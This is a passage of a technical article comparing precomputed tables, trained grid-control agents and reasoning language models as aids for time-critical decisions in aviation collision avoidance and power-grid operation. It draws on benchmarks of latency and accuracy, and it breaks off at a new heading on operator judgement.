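In the 2012 simulations, the table cut the risk of collision by 47% compared with TCAS and gave 40% fewer alerts. Later estimates of the safety gain are mostly smaller. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022), which added the system to the UN aviation agency's standards, puts the reduction in near mid-air collisions at about 20% compared with the current TCAS. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* found about 60% fewer advisories and a safety benefit of 16 to 24% when all pilots follow their advisories, or about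 47% when one of them does not.

The 47% matters because pilots often don't comply. In radar data from EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), eight seconds after an initial TCAS advisory, pilots were correctly following it in only 55% of cases. The table allows for a range of delays, while the rules in TCAS are based on one standard reaction.

All these gains come from simulated encounters and are improvements on TCAS, which already works well. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both do and both crews respond. The European Union (2025) now accepts either TCAS or ACAS X on airliners, but in April 2025 EUROCONTROL could not yet say when the first aircraft with ACAS X would fly in Europe.

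Engineers can also test a table made in advance more thoroughly than anyone could check an answer computed during the emergency. According to Katz and colleagues, the developers spent 15 months tuning ACAS X, flew 279 scripted encounters and then tried the airliner version on ordinary flights for nine months. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) checked every entry in the drone version's tables against ten properties that other researchers had proposed for the system. Four of the ten failed in at least one table, though it isn't clear whether the tables or the proposed properties are wrong.

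### What the table leaves out

Answers computed in advance can be less reliable in situations the designers did not consider. On approaches to parallel runways, where two aircraft deliberately fly close together, the 2012 version of ACAS X gave over a third more alerts than TCAS because the designers had not included the procedure in their model. The remedy was a separate mode, ACAS Xo, for operations of this kind.

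Tables also grow quickly. The drone version can order turns as well, so it needs more numbers to describe a situation, and one table covers

10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 = 89.8 million situations

There are five such tables of 944 megabytes each, one for each previous advisory. One more variable with ten possible values would raise the total from 4.7 to 47 gigabytes. The designers therefore didn't build a table for encounters with several intruders. ACAS X looks up each intruder separately and picks the advisory whose worst result for any intruder is the least bad.

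An electricity grid has far too many possible states for this method. The simulated grid that researchers use most for the tests below has 118 substations and 186 lines. If each line is either in service or out, there are 2¹⁸⁶, or about 10⁵⁶, combinations, even without counting power plants and customers.

### Written plans

Grid companies can still store answers for a small selection of cases. For example, they prepare curative actions under ACER's methodology, such as opening a particular coupler if line A fails. Engineers have time to check such a plan beforehand, and an operator can read it in seconds.

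A company can realistically write plans only for single failures and a few well-known combinations. Covering 500 possible failures one at a time takes 500 plans, but covering every pair takes 124,750 and every group of three takes 20.7 million. Each plan also assumes a certain pattern of wind, demand and maintenance, so planning for ten patterns would raise the number for pairs to about 1.2 million. The limited set a company can write might not cover an event like the Ohio storm of June 2022, which took out 42 lines.

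A plan that almost fits the situation can be dangerous. Suppose the plan for losing line A is to open a coupler in the north, which sends power over a neighbouring line. If that line is out for maintenance, the plan makes matters worse. The operator has to notice the outage or run a load flow before carrying out the plan.

An assistant could also try all 500 old plans on the grid as it is now, including those written for other failures, because a remedy for a different fault in the same area may work here too. Testing all the plans against 500 failures each takes 2,500 seconds on one core, or about 31 seconds on 80 cores, which fits within line B's 80 seconds.

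### Learning to run a power network

A trained neural network can give an answer for a situation that nobody listed, because it applies what it learned from similar ones. The usual training method for grid control is reinforcement learning. A program called an agent controls a simulated grid, tries actions and receives a reward after each step, for example when it keeps lines below their limits. Training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that maps the state of the grid directly to an action. Training may take days, but the finished policy gives an answer in milliseconds.

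The grid company RTE started Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions for such agents. The agent makes a decision for every five minutes of simulated time. An "opponent" disconnects lines without warning, and a line that stays overloaded too long disconnects automatically. The run ends if customers lose power, and the aim is to keep it going as long as possible at low cost.

Matthias Dorfer and colleagues at the Austrian company enliteAI won the 2022 edition with the agent in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero*. They adapted AlphaZero, a program that had mastered chess and Go. Its network gives every action a probability P of being the right one. A tree search then simulates promising actions and what could follow them. In each situation, it next explores the action with the highest value of

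Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result of the action, N the number of visits to this situation, n the number of times the search has tried this action, and c a constant. With c = 1 and N = 100, an untried action with P = 0.3 starts with a bonus of 3, and one with P = 0.01 starts with a bonus of 0.1. The search therefore starts with the actions to which the network gives the highest P. An action's bonus shrinks each time it is tried, so if its results are poor, the search moves on to others.

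The network then trains on the search's results, so the next search starts from better guesses. Each search ends once it has found enough different ways to bring the grid back to safety for a certain number of steps. As training progressed, the search needed fewer simulations to reach that point.

The test covered 520 simulated weeks on the grid with 118 substations:

| Method | Share of steps survived | Computing time per step |
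|---|---|---|
| No action | 19.2% | 9 ms |
| Network's first choice | 50.4% | 13 ms |
| Best of all 2,000 actions, by simulation | 61.1% | 153 ms |
| Best of the network's top 25, by simulation | 65.3% | 34 ms |
| Redispatch only | 74.5% | 31 ms |
| Tree search that knows the future | 76.9% | 1,714 ms |
| Network's top 5, combined with redispatch | 82.1% | 53 ms |

The times are averages for one processor core over all steps, including calm ones in which the agent had nothing to do. A decision in an emergency takes longer.

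Simulating the 25 actions the network ranked highest, instead of just taking the top one, added 21 milliseconds a step and raised survival from 50% to 65%. It also did better than simulating all 2,000 actions, in less than a quarter of the time. Simulation alone picks the action that most relieves the current overload, even if that action causes trouble an hour later, and the network had apparently learned which actions cause such trouble. The full tree search did better still, but it was given future demand and weather, so its result shows what would be possible with perfect forecasts.

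The agent that combined switching with redispatch also used 60% less redispatch and curtailment than redispatch alone. In a demonstration for operators, it produced recommendations in under a second.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) puts the figure for a later version at under three seconds. Either version is fast enough for an operator who needs two minutes to review the advice.

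The agent also planned whole days in advance, in a test on 246 simulated days with overloads. A setting lets the planner favor switching or redispatch. With the setting in the middle, the agent used a fifth as much redispatch as a redispatch-only plan and just over half as many switching operations as a switching-only plan. It left 0.4% of the original overload, compared with 5.2% for switching alone.

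### A harder test

The demonstrations are now several years old. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) is a newer benchmark from MIT, RTE and several other grid companies and research groups. Its agents have to run a grid for a month instead of a week.

| Grid | Best average survival |
|---|---|
| 14 substations | 99% |
| 36 substations, with opponent | 29% |
| 118 substations, maintenance only | 19% |
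| 118 substations, with opponent and batteries | 28% |

These figures are for switching actions. With redispatch alone, the best algorithm kept the largest grid running for 25% of the month and the smallest for only 17%.

A simple rule borrowed from operators, to leave the grid alone while every line is below 95% of its limit, helped more than the choice of algorithm. One algorithm kept the smallest grid running for 7% of the month without the rule and 86% with it. Explicit safety constraints hurt the one algorithm that used them, which performed poorly even on a grid with 14 substations and still broke the constraints.

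The 28% comes from a harder test than the 82% of 2022, so it doesn't mean that methods have become worse. The runs are four times as long, the agents could choose from only 50 switching actions, and training had to fit into 48 hours. Marchesini and colleagues also deliberately tested standard algorithms, without a tree search or a simulator to check their choices. The results are better read as a baseline for the field than as its limit, but they show that success on a small grid is weak evidence of success on a large one.

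Survival is also a harsh way to judge an assistant. Suppose an agent has to step in 100 times a month, at regular intervals, and one in 30 of its actions is a fatal mistake. It would survive 28% of the month on average, although 29 in 30 of its recommendations were acceptable. No company would let such an agent control a grid alone, but an operator might find it useful if something caught the fatal mistakes before they were carried out.

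Real grids are even harder. Marchesini and colleagues note that real grids have hundreds to thousands of nodes, that the benchmark's data are realistic but artificial, and that random line failures don't replace a complete N-1 check. The simulator also lets any element of a substation connect to either busbar, which real switches often don't allow.

### Replacing the simulator

A surrogate is a trained model that imitates a slow simulator. To build one for a grid, a company runs a very large number of AC load flows and trains a neural network to predict their results from the same inputs. The surrogate predicts what an action would do but, unlike a policy, doesn't choose one. An ordinary search can use it to test many more candidate actions than it could with the simulator in the same time. The surrogate can also predict voltages, which the DC approximation leaves out.

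Switching is difficult to handle because it changes the grid that the neural network learned to imitate. Donnot's LEAP nets address this by learning how individual layout changes shift their internal description of the grid, then adding up these shifts to predict the effects of combinations absent from training. Tests on historical data from the French grid suggested that this could help assess emergency actions quickly. The method is less certain to work when two substation splits have little effect separately but a large effect together. Grid foundation models are a more ambitious attempt, trained on many different grids so that a new layout differs less from the training data.

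A surrogate with a small average error can still raise too many false alarms. Suppose its errors on line B have a standard deviation of 1% of the line's limit, or 12 MW. The cheaper remedy for B left only 20 MW to spare, so the surrogate would wrongly predict an overload about 5% of the time. An N-1 check produces thousands of line flows. If 50 of them are as close to their limits as this one, and the errors are independent, there is a 91% chance of at least one false alarm. A search that rejected every remedy with a predicted overload would therefore lose nearly all its good ones. It would do better to keep remedies whose predicted overloads are small and check them with an AC load flow.

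To save memory on small aircraft, researchers trained neural networks to imitate the ACAS X collision avoidance tables. According to *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), a network needs a thousandth of the storage and performs about as well as the table in simulation.

Boniol and colleagues compared five such networks with the drone tables entry by entry. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99% of cases where the tables called for no manoeuvre, but in only 57 to 70% of cases where they called for one. An overall average hides this difference. If 95% of situations need no manoeuvre, a network that is right in 97% of those and 60% of the others still averages 95%.

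The two findings are compatible. A gentle left turn in place of a sharp one counts as a mismatch but may still avoid the collision, and the system can correct itself a second later. But *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) warns that a wrong advisory could send the aircraft towards the intruder. A grid surrogate could make similarly dangerous errors if its training data come mostly from calm hours.

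As a precaution, engineers can keep the table's original entries wherever the network gets them wrong. This "safety net" raises the memory needed for one table from about 0.5 to at least 65 megabytes. It works because they can check the network against all 90 million entries. A grid company cannot check its surrogate against all 10⁵⁶ combinations of lines, so it doesn't know in advance where the surrogate is wrong.

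The drone tables may not need an imitation. Boniol and colleagues compressed each table without error into a decision diagram, a chain of yes-or-no questions that merges identical branches. Each diagram takes up 2 to 3 megabytes. On a desktop computer, an answer took 0.5 microseconds on average, compared with 1.6 for a neural network and 123 for the full table. On a specialised chip, no answer took longer than 2.2 microseconds. But the diagrams store only the best advisory and not the scores of the others, so they cannot handle several intruders at once.

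### When the emergency is new

Prepared answers work best for expected faults, which the company may already have a written plan for. They are least reliable in unforeseen emergencies, when the operator most needs help.

Fuxjäger and colleagues ran a small test of this by letting their agent make switching plans for a forecast and then changing the wind. In two cases all wind farms produced 10% more or less than expected, and in two others output rose by 25% in one half of the grid and fell by 25% in the other. Over 75% of the actions still reduced the overload compared with doing nothing. A small share made it much worse, in some cases causing potentially disastrous overloads. A few such failures occurred even when the forecast was right, but they were more frequent and often larger when it was wrong.

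This was a mild test because the grid stayed the same and only the wind changed. The list of actions is a more basic limit. The grid of the 2022 competition allowed 72,958 switching actions, too many to train a network on with the available computers. Dorfer and colleagues therefore kept the 2,000 that a simple search had chosen most often. Their network cannot propose any of the other 97%, and an unusual fault may well need one of them. The simulated opponent also disconnected only lines from a fixed list.

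A prepared answer can still be useful in a new situation. For example, a new combination of failures may overload a power line that the neural network has relieved many times in training. But the network's output looks the same whether its answer is good or bad.

### Propose fast, check slowly

The assistant can tell good actions from bad ones by simulating the network's proposals before showing them. The network then needs only one good action among its proposals, and its mistakes use up computing time instead of causing an overload. The top-25 agent worked this way, though it checked each action only against the grid's state at that moment.

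For line B, a proper check would cover the 500 possible failures as well, and preferably the next hour, in case the wind changes. At 10 milliseconds per AC load flow, the check takes this long:

| Check | Load flows | One core | 80 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 proposals, present state only | 25 | 0.25 seconds | Almost none |
| 25 proposals, 500 failures | 12,500 | 2 minutes | 1.6 seconds |
| Best 5, 500 failures, every 5 minutes for an hour | 30,000 | 5 minutes | 4 seconds |
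| The same with five wind forecasts | 150,000 | 25 minutes | 19 seconds |

The assistant could test all 25 proposals against the 500 failures, then put the best five through the longest check. Both steps would take about 20 seconds in total on 80 cores if the work divides perfectly. With three seconds for the network's proposals, the total is 23 of the 80 seconds available. Putting all 25 through the longest check would take too long, at 94 seconds.

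Whether 25 proposals are enough depends on how many pass. In the tests by Westerbeck and colleagues, 16.9% of the candidates on the smaller grid passed the AC check. If a network's proposals did no better, and each passed or failed independently, the chance that at least one of the 25 passes would be

1 − 0.831²⁵ = 99%

and the chance of at least two, which would give the operator a reserve, 94%. The real chances are probably lower, because a network tends to propose similar actions and similar actions fail together. In an emergency unlike anything in training, all 25 may fail for the same reason.

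Even if none of the proposals works, the check takes only about five seconds, which leaves 75 seconds for an ordinary search. The assistant could also start that search immediately on 60 of the 80 cores and run the check on the other 20, where it would take a little over six seconds. The 2022 agent's 2,000 actions are no longer a hard limit in this arrangement, because the search can cover the remaining actions.

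If all 25 proposals are bad, the check cannot supply a good one. It rejects an action only for problems that a load flow shows, so it misses generators falling out of step. If the grid model wrongly shows a switch as closed, both the network's proposals and the load flows that check them rely on that error, and a bad action can pass all 500 tests.

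## Can language models that reason at length meet a deadline?

A trained policy answers in milliseconds, but it can only pick from a fixed list of actions. A language model is more flexible because an operator can describe an unfamiliar fault to it in ordinary words, and it can work through the problem in writing before recommending anything. That writing can take from a second to several minutes.

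### Why longer reasoning takes more time

A language model writes one token (a short word or part of a longer one) at a time. Each token takes one pass through the network, and every pass takes about the same amount of calculation. One pass is enough to finish a familiar phrase but not to compare three switching plans. If the model writes down intermediate results, later tokens can build on them, so it can spread a hard problem over thousands of passes. It can also correct a mistake or try another approach. Developers train reasoning models to write at length like this before they answer.

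The passes have to run one after another, because each token depends on the ones before it. A grid company can divide 500 load flows among 80 processor cores, but it can't divide a single line of reasoning like that. It can run several attempts side by side and keep the best, though each attempt still takes its full time. Reading is much quicker than writing, since the model processes all the tokens of a question together. The time for a long answer therefore depends mainly on its length:

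time = tokens written / tokens per second

In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that response time on DeepSeek's commercial service rose almost perfectly linearly with the number of tokens generated. Each token took 0.047 seconds, which is about 21 tokens a second. A faster service might generate 80 tokens a second. The table shows how much text each speed allows.

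| Time for computing | At 80 tokens a second | At 21 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 48,000 tokens | 12,700 tokens |
| 4 minutes (the 20-minute example) | 19,200 tokens | 5,100 tokens |
| 80 seconds (line B) | 6,400 tokens | 1,700 tokens |

Time spent on simulations also counts against the deadline. If an assistant with ten minutes runs six simulations of 20 seconds each, it has eight minutes left for writing, enough for 38,400 tokens at the faster speed. On line B, two N-1 checks of five seconds each and a recommendation of 300 tokens leave about 5,300 tokens for reasoning.

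Some faults will need more reasoning than others. One that takes 15,000 tokens would miss line B's deadline even at the faster speed.

### Three games that do not wait

In most tests of language models, nothing changes until the model answers. Wen and colleagues built three games that keep going while the model works out its answer. In Freeway, the player crosses a road with moving cars and returns to the start if hit. In Snake, the player steers a growing snake towards apples that soon disappear, while avoiding walls, obstacles and the snake's own body. In Overcooked, the player makes soup with a scripted partner.

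Each game advances one step after a fixed number of tokens, between 4,000 and 32,000, whether or not the model has finished. If it hasn't, the player keeps moving in the same direction or, in Overcooked, stands still. Counting tokens instead of seconds means the results don't depend on the computer. At 80 tokens a second, a step would last between 50 seconds and almost seven minutes, which is close to the times in a control room.

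A quick agent used DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, to choose one action per step. A planning agent used DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, to write a plan for several steps. A third agent, AgileThinker, ran both models at once. Wen and colleagues ran each agent 32 times per game and setting. Scores range from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best result in any run. The table gives average scores over the three games at medium difficulty.

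| Tokens per step | Quick agent | Planning agent | Both in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The planning agent did best when it had plenty of time, but it lost most of its score when the limit fell from 16,000 to 8,000 tokens per step. Its plans still suited the situation at the start of its reasoning but were out of date by the end. In one game of Snake, it correctly worked out that the nearest apple led into a trap, but the snake had moved on while the agent was reasoning, and the plan steered the snake into a wall.

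The quick agent, by contrast, did worse as the games got harder. With 8,000 tokens per step, it scored 0.89 on easy versions, 0.39 on medium ones and 0.15 on hard ones. In Snake, it went for the nearest apple and was trapped three steps later. The combined system's score fell less, from 0.88 on easy versions to 0.50 on hard ones.

The combined system works because unfinished reasoning can be useful. R1 reasons continuously. Towards the end of each step, V3 receives the current game state and whatever R1 has written so far, then picks an action. A warning that an apple leads into a trap may still be true two steps later, even if the rest of the plan no longer applies. V3 needs enough time to use R1's reasoning. Out of 8,000 tokens per step, the best allowance for V3 was about 5,000 in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games.

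Wen and colleagues repeated the test in real time, with six-minute steps. The combined system averaged 0.74, the quick agent 0.39 and the planning agent 0.05.

Running both models helps most when there is time for some reasoning but not enough to finish it. Otherwise, one model alone can do better. Wen and colleagues also tried a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on the hard versions. With 8,000 tokens per step, the combination averaged 0.55, compared with 0.42 for the quick agent and 0.06 for the planning agent. With 4,000 tokens, the combination scored 0.39 and the quick agent alone scored 0.42. With 32,000, the planning agent alone was slightly better than the combination.

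### Why cutting off the reasoning works badly

A simpler idea is to let a reasoning model write until time runs out and then force it to answer. Wen and colleagues tried this with R1 and a limit of 4,000 tokens. R1's average score was 0.01, compared with 0.39 for the model that didn't reason at length.

A reasoning model usually reaches its conclusion near the end. If the limit interrupts it in the middle of a comparison, it may have no conclusion to report, and in these games the forced answer was typically to take no action. R1 did well only when its reasoning fit within the limit. In Overcooked at medium difficulty, it scored 0.66 with a limit of 8,000 tokens and zero with 4,000. This kind of reasoning is therefore not an anytime algorithm, which would have had a usable answer ready at 4,000 tokens.

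Setting a limit in advance didn't solve the problem either. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash has a built-in setting for the length of its reasoning, but it often wrote more than the setting allowed. In Freeway it scored 0.93 with 32,000 tokens per step but only 0.09 with 8,000, which was less than the 0.12 it scored with reasoning switched off.

Alternatively, the model can write a program that chooses an action for each new state almost at once. In Freeway, R1's programs scored about 0.95 at the two slowest clock speeds, because an ordinary search can find a safe way across the road. In Snake, where no simple method works, the programs never scored above 0.24.

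### A faster clock

Steps of several minutes are long for a game. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in October on games that run at more usual speeds, such as Mario, Snake and Tetris. Their benchmark has 180 tasks across six games, 60 of which are used for the final test. A score of 100 means reaching a fixed target, such as 260 lines in Tetris.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, set to a medium amount of reasoning, and Jev, a decision model, each played six games. A decision model scores the actions on a list instead of writing text. When the games paused for each response, GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of the six. When the games kept running while the models responded, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.5 points and Jev averaged 13.5.

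| Model | Type | Seconds per response | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | Language | 19.0 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | Language | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed | Language | 1.6 | 6.0 |
| StartLux 27B | Decision | 0.8 | 16.6 |
| Jev | Decision | 0.5 | 13.5 |
| Open-Jev-2B | Decision | 0.4 | 1.7 |

Speed alone was not enough, as the last row shows. StartLux 27B scored highest of all 13 models but reached only a sixth of the target.

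Jev lost points in five games when the clock ran, but not in Bird, where the player times the flaps of a bird's wings to pass between pipes. In Bird, the model can schedule several flaps in advance, which Pan and colleagues suggest made its delays matter less.

The slow model, GPT-6.1-sol, then prepared the fast one, Jev. Between games, GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tested corrections in paused copies of the game and wrote short instructions, such as to release the jump button before jumping again. Jev practised with these drafts at full speed, and GPT-6.1-sol revised them. New instructions replaced the old ones only if they raised Jev's score on separate tasks. Jev played alone in the final test. Two rounds of this preparation raised its average score from 13.5 to 24.2 and cost about $24 in computing fees.

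Testing the instructions was essential. In a one-round comparison, instructions that GPT-6.1-sol wrote from the failures alone left Jev's score at 13.1, while instructions that both models had tested raised it to 19.4. The finished instructions also raised a smaller StartLux model's score from 12.2 to 25.1, but they made StartLux 27B worse in two games.

A grid company could divide the work the same way, since it can pause and reset its simulator at will. A slow model could study simulated faults overnight and write instructions for a fast assistant. The instructions would help least with faults that the simulations didn't include.

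### Training under a running clock

Developers usually train reasoning models on problems that don't change while the model reasons, such as mathematics and programming, so the models never learn that delay can do harm. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (November 2026), Schneider, Schneider and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on versions of Snake and Frogger, a road-crossing game, that kept moving while the model reasoned. The time limits, 50 to 400 tokens per step, were much tighter than in the DeepSeek tests.

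The training differed from the usual method in three ways. The game advanced while the model was reasoning, so slow answers led to losses. Each new state of the game went into the text as soon as it appeared, so the model could revise its decision while still reasoning. Training began with 1,600 tokens per step and gradually reduced that number.

How much each change helped depended on the number of tokens per step. In Snake with 50 tokens per step, a model with ordinary training earned 2% of the possible reward. Training in a moving game raised this to 55%, adding new states to the text raised it to 60%, and the gradual reduction raised it to 85%. With 200 tokens per step, adding new states raised the reward from 56% to 94%, the largest gain after that from the moving game itself.

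Schneider and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause. The figures below come from a Frogger task not used in training, with 50 tokens per step.

| Training method | Lost by acting too late | Lost by a wrong action | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed limit on reasoning | 0% | 76% | 24% |
| Moving game, all three changes | 19% | 12% | 69% |

The fixed limit did less harm here than when Wen and colleagues cut off R1, probably because this model had trained with the limit and learned to write less. With 400 tokens per step, the model won 97% of games, slightly more than with the new method. Under tighter limits, it had to stop at the same point in easy and hard situations, whereas the new method let it answer quickly in some and take several steps to reason in others.

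Averaged over all speeds, the model earned 33 percentage points more of the possible reward than the best model without such training, which answered without reasoning. On unfamiliar tasks, the lead was 55 points. AgileThinker earned only 18% on those tasks, against 83% for the new method. Its low score is consistent with its earlier success, because 50 to 400 tokens leave little room for two models to cooperate, and both parts of the system came from one small model.

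A grid simulator could provide the changing environment that this training needs. Schneider and colleagues tested only one small model on flat boards with a few possible moves, so it is still unclear whether the method works for larger models or for problems as complicated as operating a grid.

### How far can games stand in for a control room?

Some of the differences make slow responses less of a problem in the control room. A player needs a good action at nearly every step, while an operator may need only one or two in an emergency. A response time of 19 seconds is far too slow for Mario, but four such responses fit into line B's 80 seconds. GPT-6.1-sol's score of 1.5 is therefore a poor guide to its value to an operator. The grid also changes less between faults than a road full of cars, so a plan usually stays valid for longer.

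The control room is harder than the games in other ways too. The games gave the models a complete and correct description of the situation, but a control room may be missing measurements, or its grid model may record a switch position incorrectly. In a game, the model's action takes effect at once, whereas an operator needs time to review a recommendation. Losing a game does no harm, so researchers can accept a method that fails in 31% of cases.

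The exact limits, such as 8,000 tokens per step, probably don't carry over to a grid. The sudden failure of interrupted reasoning is more likely to, because it comes from how these models write, not from the rules of a game. Grid companies would still have to test this in real time on faults from their own grids. A test that pauses for each answer could rank the models in the wrong order, as it did with GPT-6.1-sol and Jev.

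Grid work also tends to need several responses for one recommendation, because the model has to read the result of each simulation and write again. At 19 seconds per response, five responses take 95 seconds, which is more than line B allows even if the simulations take no time.

### How long grid assistants take

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, connected a language model to a computer model of the Greek transmission grid. An operator can ask it for information such as a load forecast or the result of a load flow at a given hour. With one user, the median response took 1.9 seconds. The language model accounted for about 1.7 seconds of that and the grid calculations for 0.15. Ninety-five percent of responses arrived within 3.3 seconds.

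All users shared one graphics processor, so requests slowed each other down. With eight simultaneous users, the median response time rose to 6.9 seconds and the 95th percentile to 11.8 seconds. Two of 120 requests failed because the language model's server didn't answer in time. The grid calculations took about as long as before.

These times are acceptable for looking something up. They don't measure how long it takes to find a remedy, because the timed requests read data or ran a single load flow, without an N-1 check or a search for remedial actions. The language model was also small, with 12 billion parameters, and the grid model had only 35 nodes.

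A larger task took much longer. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) had six language models call an ordinary load flow program to run an N-1 analysis on a 118-node test grid and name the five most critical lines. The fastest model took 24.6 seconds and the slowest, GPT-5, took 92.7 seconds. Five of the six, including these two, named the same lines and the same worst overload, 137%, so GPT-5's extra time did not improve the result here. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be faster.

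A GridMind log records the timing of a simpler request, to find the cheapest power plant output for the same grid. The language model took about 3 seconds to choose the right program. Loading the grid and solving the problem took less than 4 seconds. The model then spent 26 seconds on its reply, for a total of 33 seconds.

An assistant could show the program's numbers immediately and add the explanation when it is ready. In this case, the operator would have had the numbers after 7 seconds. The explanation still had some use because it showed that the reported generation was 374 MW below the load, which suggested an error in the setup or reporting.

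### Interface or solver?

In these two systems, the language model is an interface that turns a question into a request to a conventional program and explains the result. A language model can also act as the solver and work out the remedial action itself, but the time requirements are then very different.

Suppose a model needs 20 tokens to calculate the flow on one line after one failure, using the DC formula. Checking 500 failures for line B alone would take 10,000 tokens, or about two minutes at 80 tokens a second. A load flow program on one processor core calculates the flow on every line in all 500 cases in five seconds, using the more accurate AC method. The model might also make arithmetic mistakes.

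Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, propose letting the language model plan and explain the work, but having an assistant report a number only if it comes from a trusted program and passes a separate check. In their test on charging electric cars, a language model working alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much of the requested energy undelivered as one that called an optimisation program.

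A language model can propose actions quickly if it has learned to do so without writing out its reasoning. Chehade and Zhu (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, trained GPT-4.1 mini to propose switching actions when a utility shuts off power lines to prevent wildfires. The operator may then open as many as three more lines to reduce the number of customers who lose power. The model first learned from the answers of an optimisation program that used DC load flows, then from pairs of its own answers ranked by their effect on voltage. Its output is only a short list of lines, perhaps 30 tokens, which would take less than half a second to generate at 80 tokens a second.

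Before the training, the AC load flow found no solution for half of the model's plans. After the training, it found none for less than 10%. But plans from a small conventional neural network, trained on the same optimised answers, failed even less often. The network's typical costs were also low, though it made more very expensive choices. If the task is always the same and the answer is a list of lines, a language model's flexibility is less useful, and a simpler network may work just as well.

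In *Grid-Agent*, Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025) tested a system in which a language model plans actions, such as switching lines, using batteries and reducing customers' demand, and a load flow program tries them on a copy of the grid. If the plan doesn't help, the system undoes it and the model tries again. The fastest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged less than 6 seconds for the whole process, and the two largest models took more than 16 seconds. To save time, Zhang and colleagues turned the Gemini models' written reasoning off or almost off.

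Four of the six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved every case. The two smallest solved 63% and 44%, so a small model's failures can outweigh its savings when it has to plan and not just call a program. The grids had only 14 to 69 nodes, and the tests did not compare the models with a conventional optimisation program, which might have found cheaper remedies in the same time. On a larger grid, each attempt would also need an N-1 check, which adds about five seconds on one core.

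When the window is as short as line B's, a language model fits in more easily as an interface to a conventional search. The search can start as soon as the alarm sounds, without anyone typing a question. The model can then explain the result while the operator is already looking at it. At 80 tokens a second, a 300-token explanation takes about four seconds.

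## Can an operator judge a recommendation in the time that remains?

On line B's tight schedule, the operator has two minutes to review the assistant's advice. Suppose the assistant recommends opening a coupler and moving 60 MW between power plants. The operator first has to recognize that line A is out and that its power has overloaded line B. Then the operator compares the advice with whatever plan he or she already had in mind. Finally, the operator checks for side effects, such as a new overload elsewhere or danger to a crew working in the substation. These steps all take longer when the advice is unfamiliar.

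### How experienced operators decide

The researcher Gary Klein found that experienced firefighters consider one action at a time, rather than listing the options and comparing them to pick the best. He called this recognition-primed decision-making. A firefighter recognises a fire as similar to earlier ones, thinks of a plausible action and imagines carrying it out. If the action wouldn't work, the firefighter thinks of another, and otherwise goes ahead with it.

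Anderson and colleagues describe how Frank Greitzer and Robin Podmore extended this model to grid operators. Alarms and displays remind the operator of an earlier event. The operator checks whether the comparison fits, then works out a series of steps. Unlike a firefighter, the operator can test an idea on a computer as well as mentally. In one example, three lines run side by side, one is out of service, and the other two each carry 70% of their limit. The operator reasons that if one of these failed, the other would carry 140% of its limit. The N-1 check gives 134.8%, close to this estimate. Operators can usually tell whether an action will raise or lower a voltage, but in an unusual grid state they find it hard to say by how much.

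If a recommendation matches the operator's first idea, they can check it with little more than a quick load flow calculation. If it doesn't match, they have to work out why it would help. Unfamiliar recommendations are also the most valuable, because the operator would not have thought of them. The hardest to judge may be a pair of substation splits that only work together. An operator who considers only the first split will see that it makes the overload worse and may reject the whole plan.

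### A tool that took longer to read than the problem took to solve

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022) reports a small test, in a replica control room, of whether an operator can judge a recommendation in the time that remains. The tool, ACAT, uses a neural network to recommend remedies for problems found by an N-1 check. One expert solved seven scenarios on a 118-node grid, both with and without ACAT.

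He was slower with ACAT in four of the seven scenarios, by 19 to 96%. In three of those four, he used ACAT first and solved the same scenario alone later, so his memory of it may explain the difference. In the fourth, memory should have favored ACAT because he had already solved the scenario without help, yet he took almost twice as long with ACAT. He also put more effort into checking the advice there, and his solution changed the grid only about half as much as his earlier one, so the extra time may have produced a better remedy.

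The operator judged that interpreting ACAT's advice took longer than solving the problem without it. ACAT identified places in the grid by number, while operators know them by name. It often proposed disconnecting customers, which he never needed to do, and it never proposed switching a line or starting a power plant. In most scenarios, he trusted his written procedures more than ACAT.

ACAT was an early prototype, and one person's results are weak evidence about operators in general. Some of the faults are easy to fix, since a program can look up a substation's name almost instantly. But an operator with only two minutes to decide doesn't have a minute to translate numbers into substation names.

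In one scenario the operator was about twice as fast with ACAT. He tested a complete remedy on the study computer, then left out one step on the simulated live grid because he was confident the rest would be enough. Some limits were still breached. An assistant could catch such an omission by running a load flow on the actions the operator has actually entered.

### Advice before or after one's own judgement

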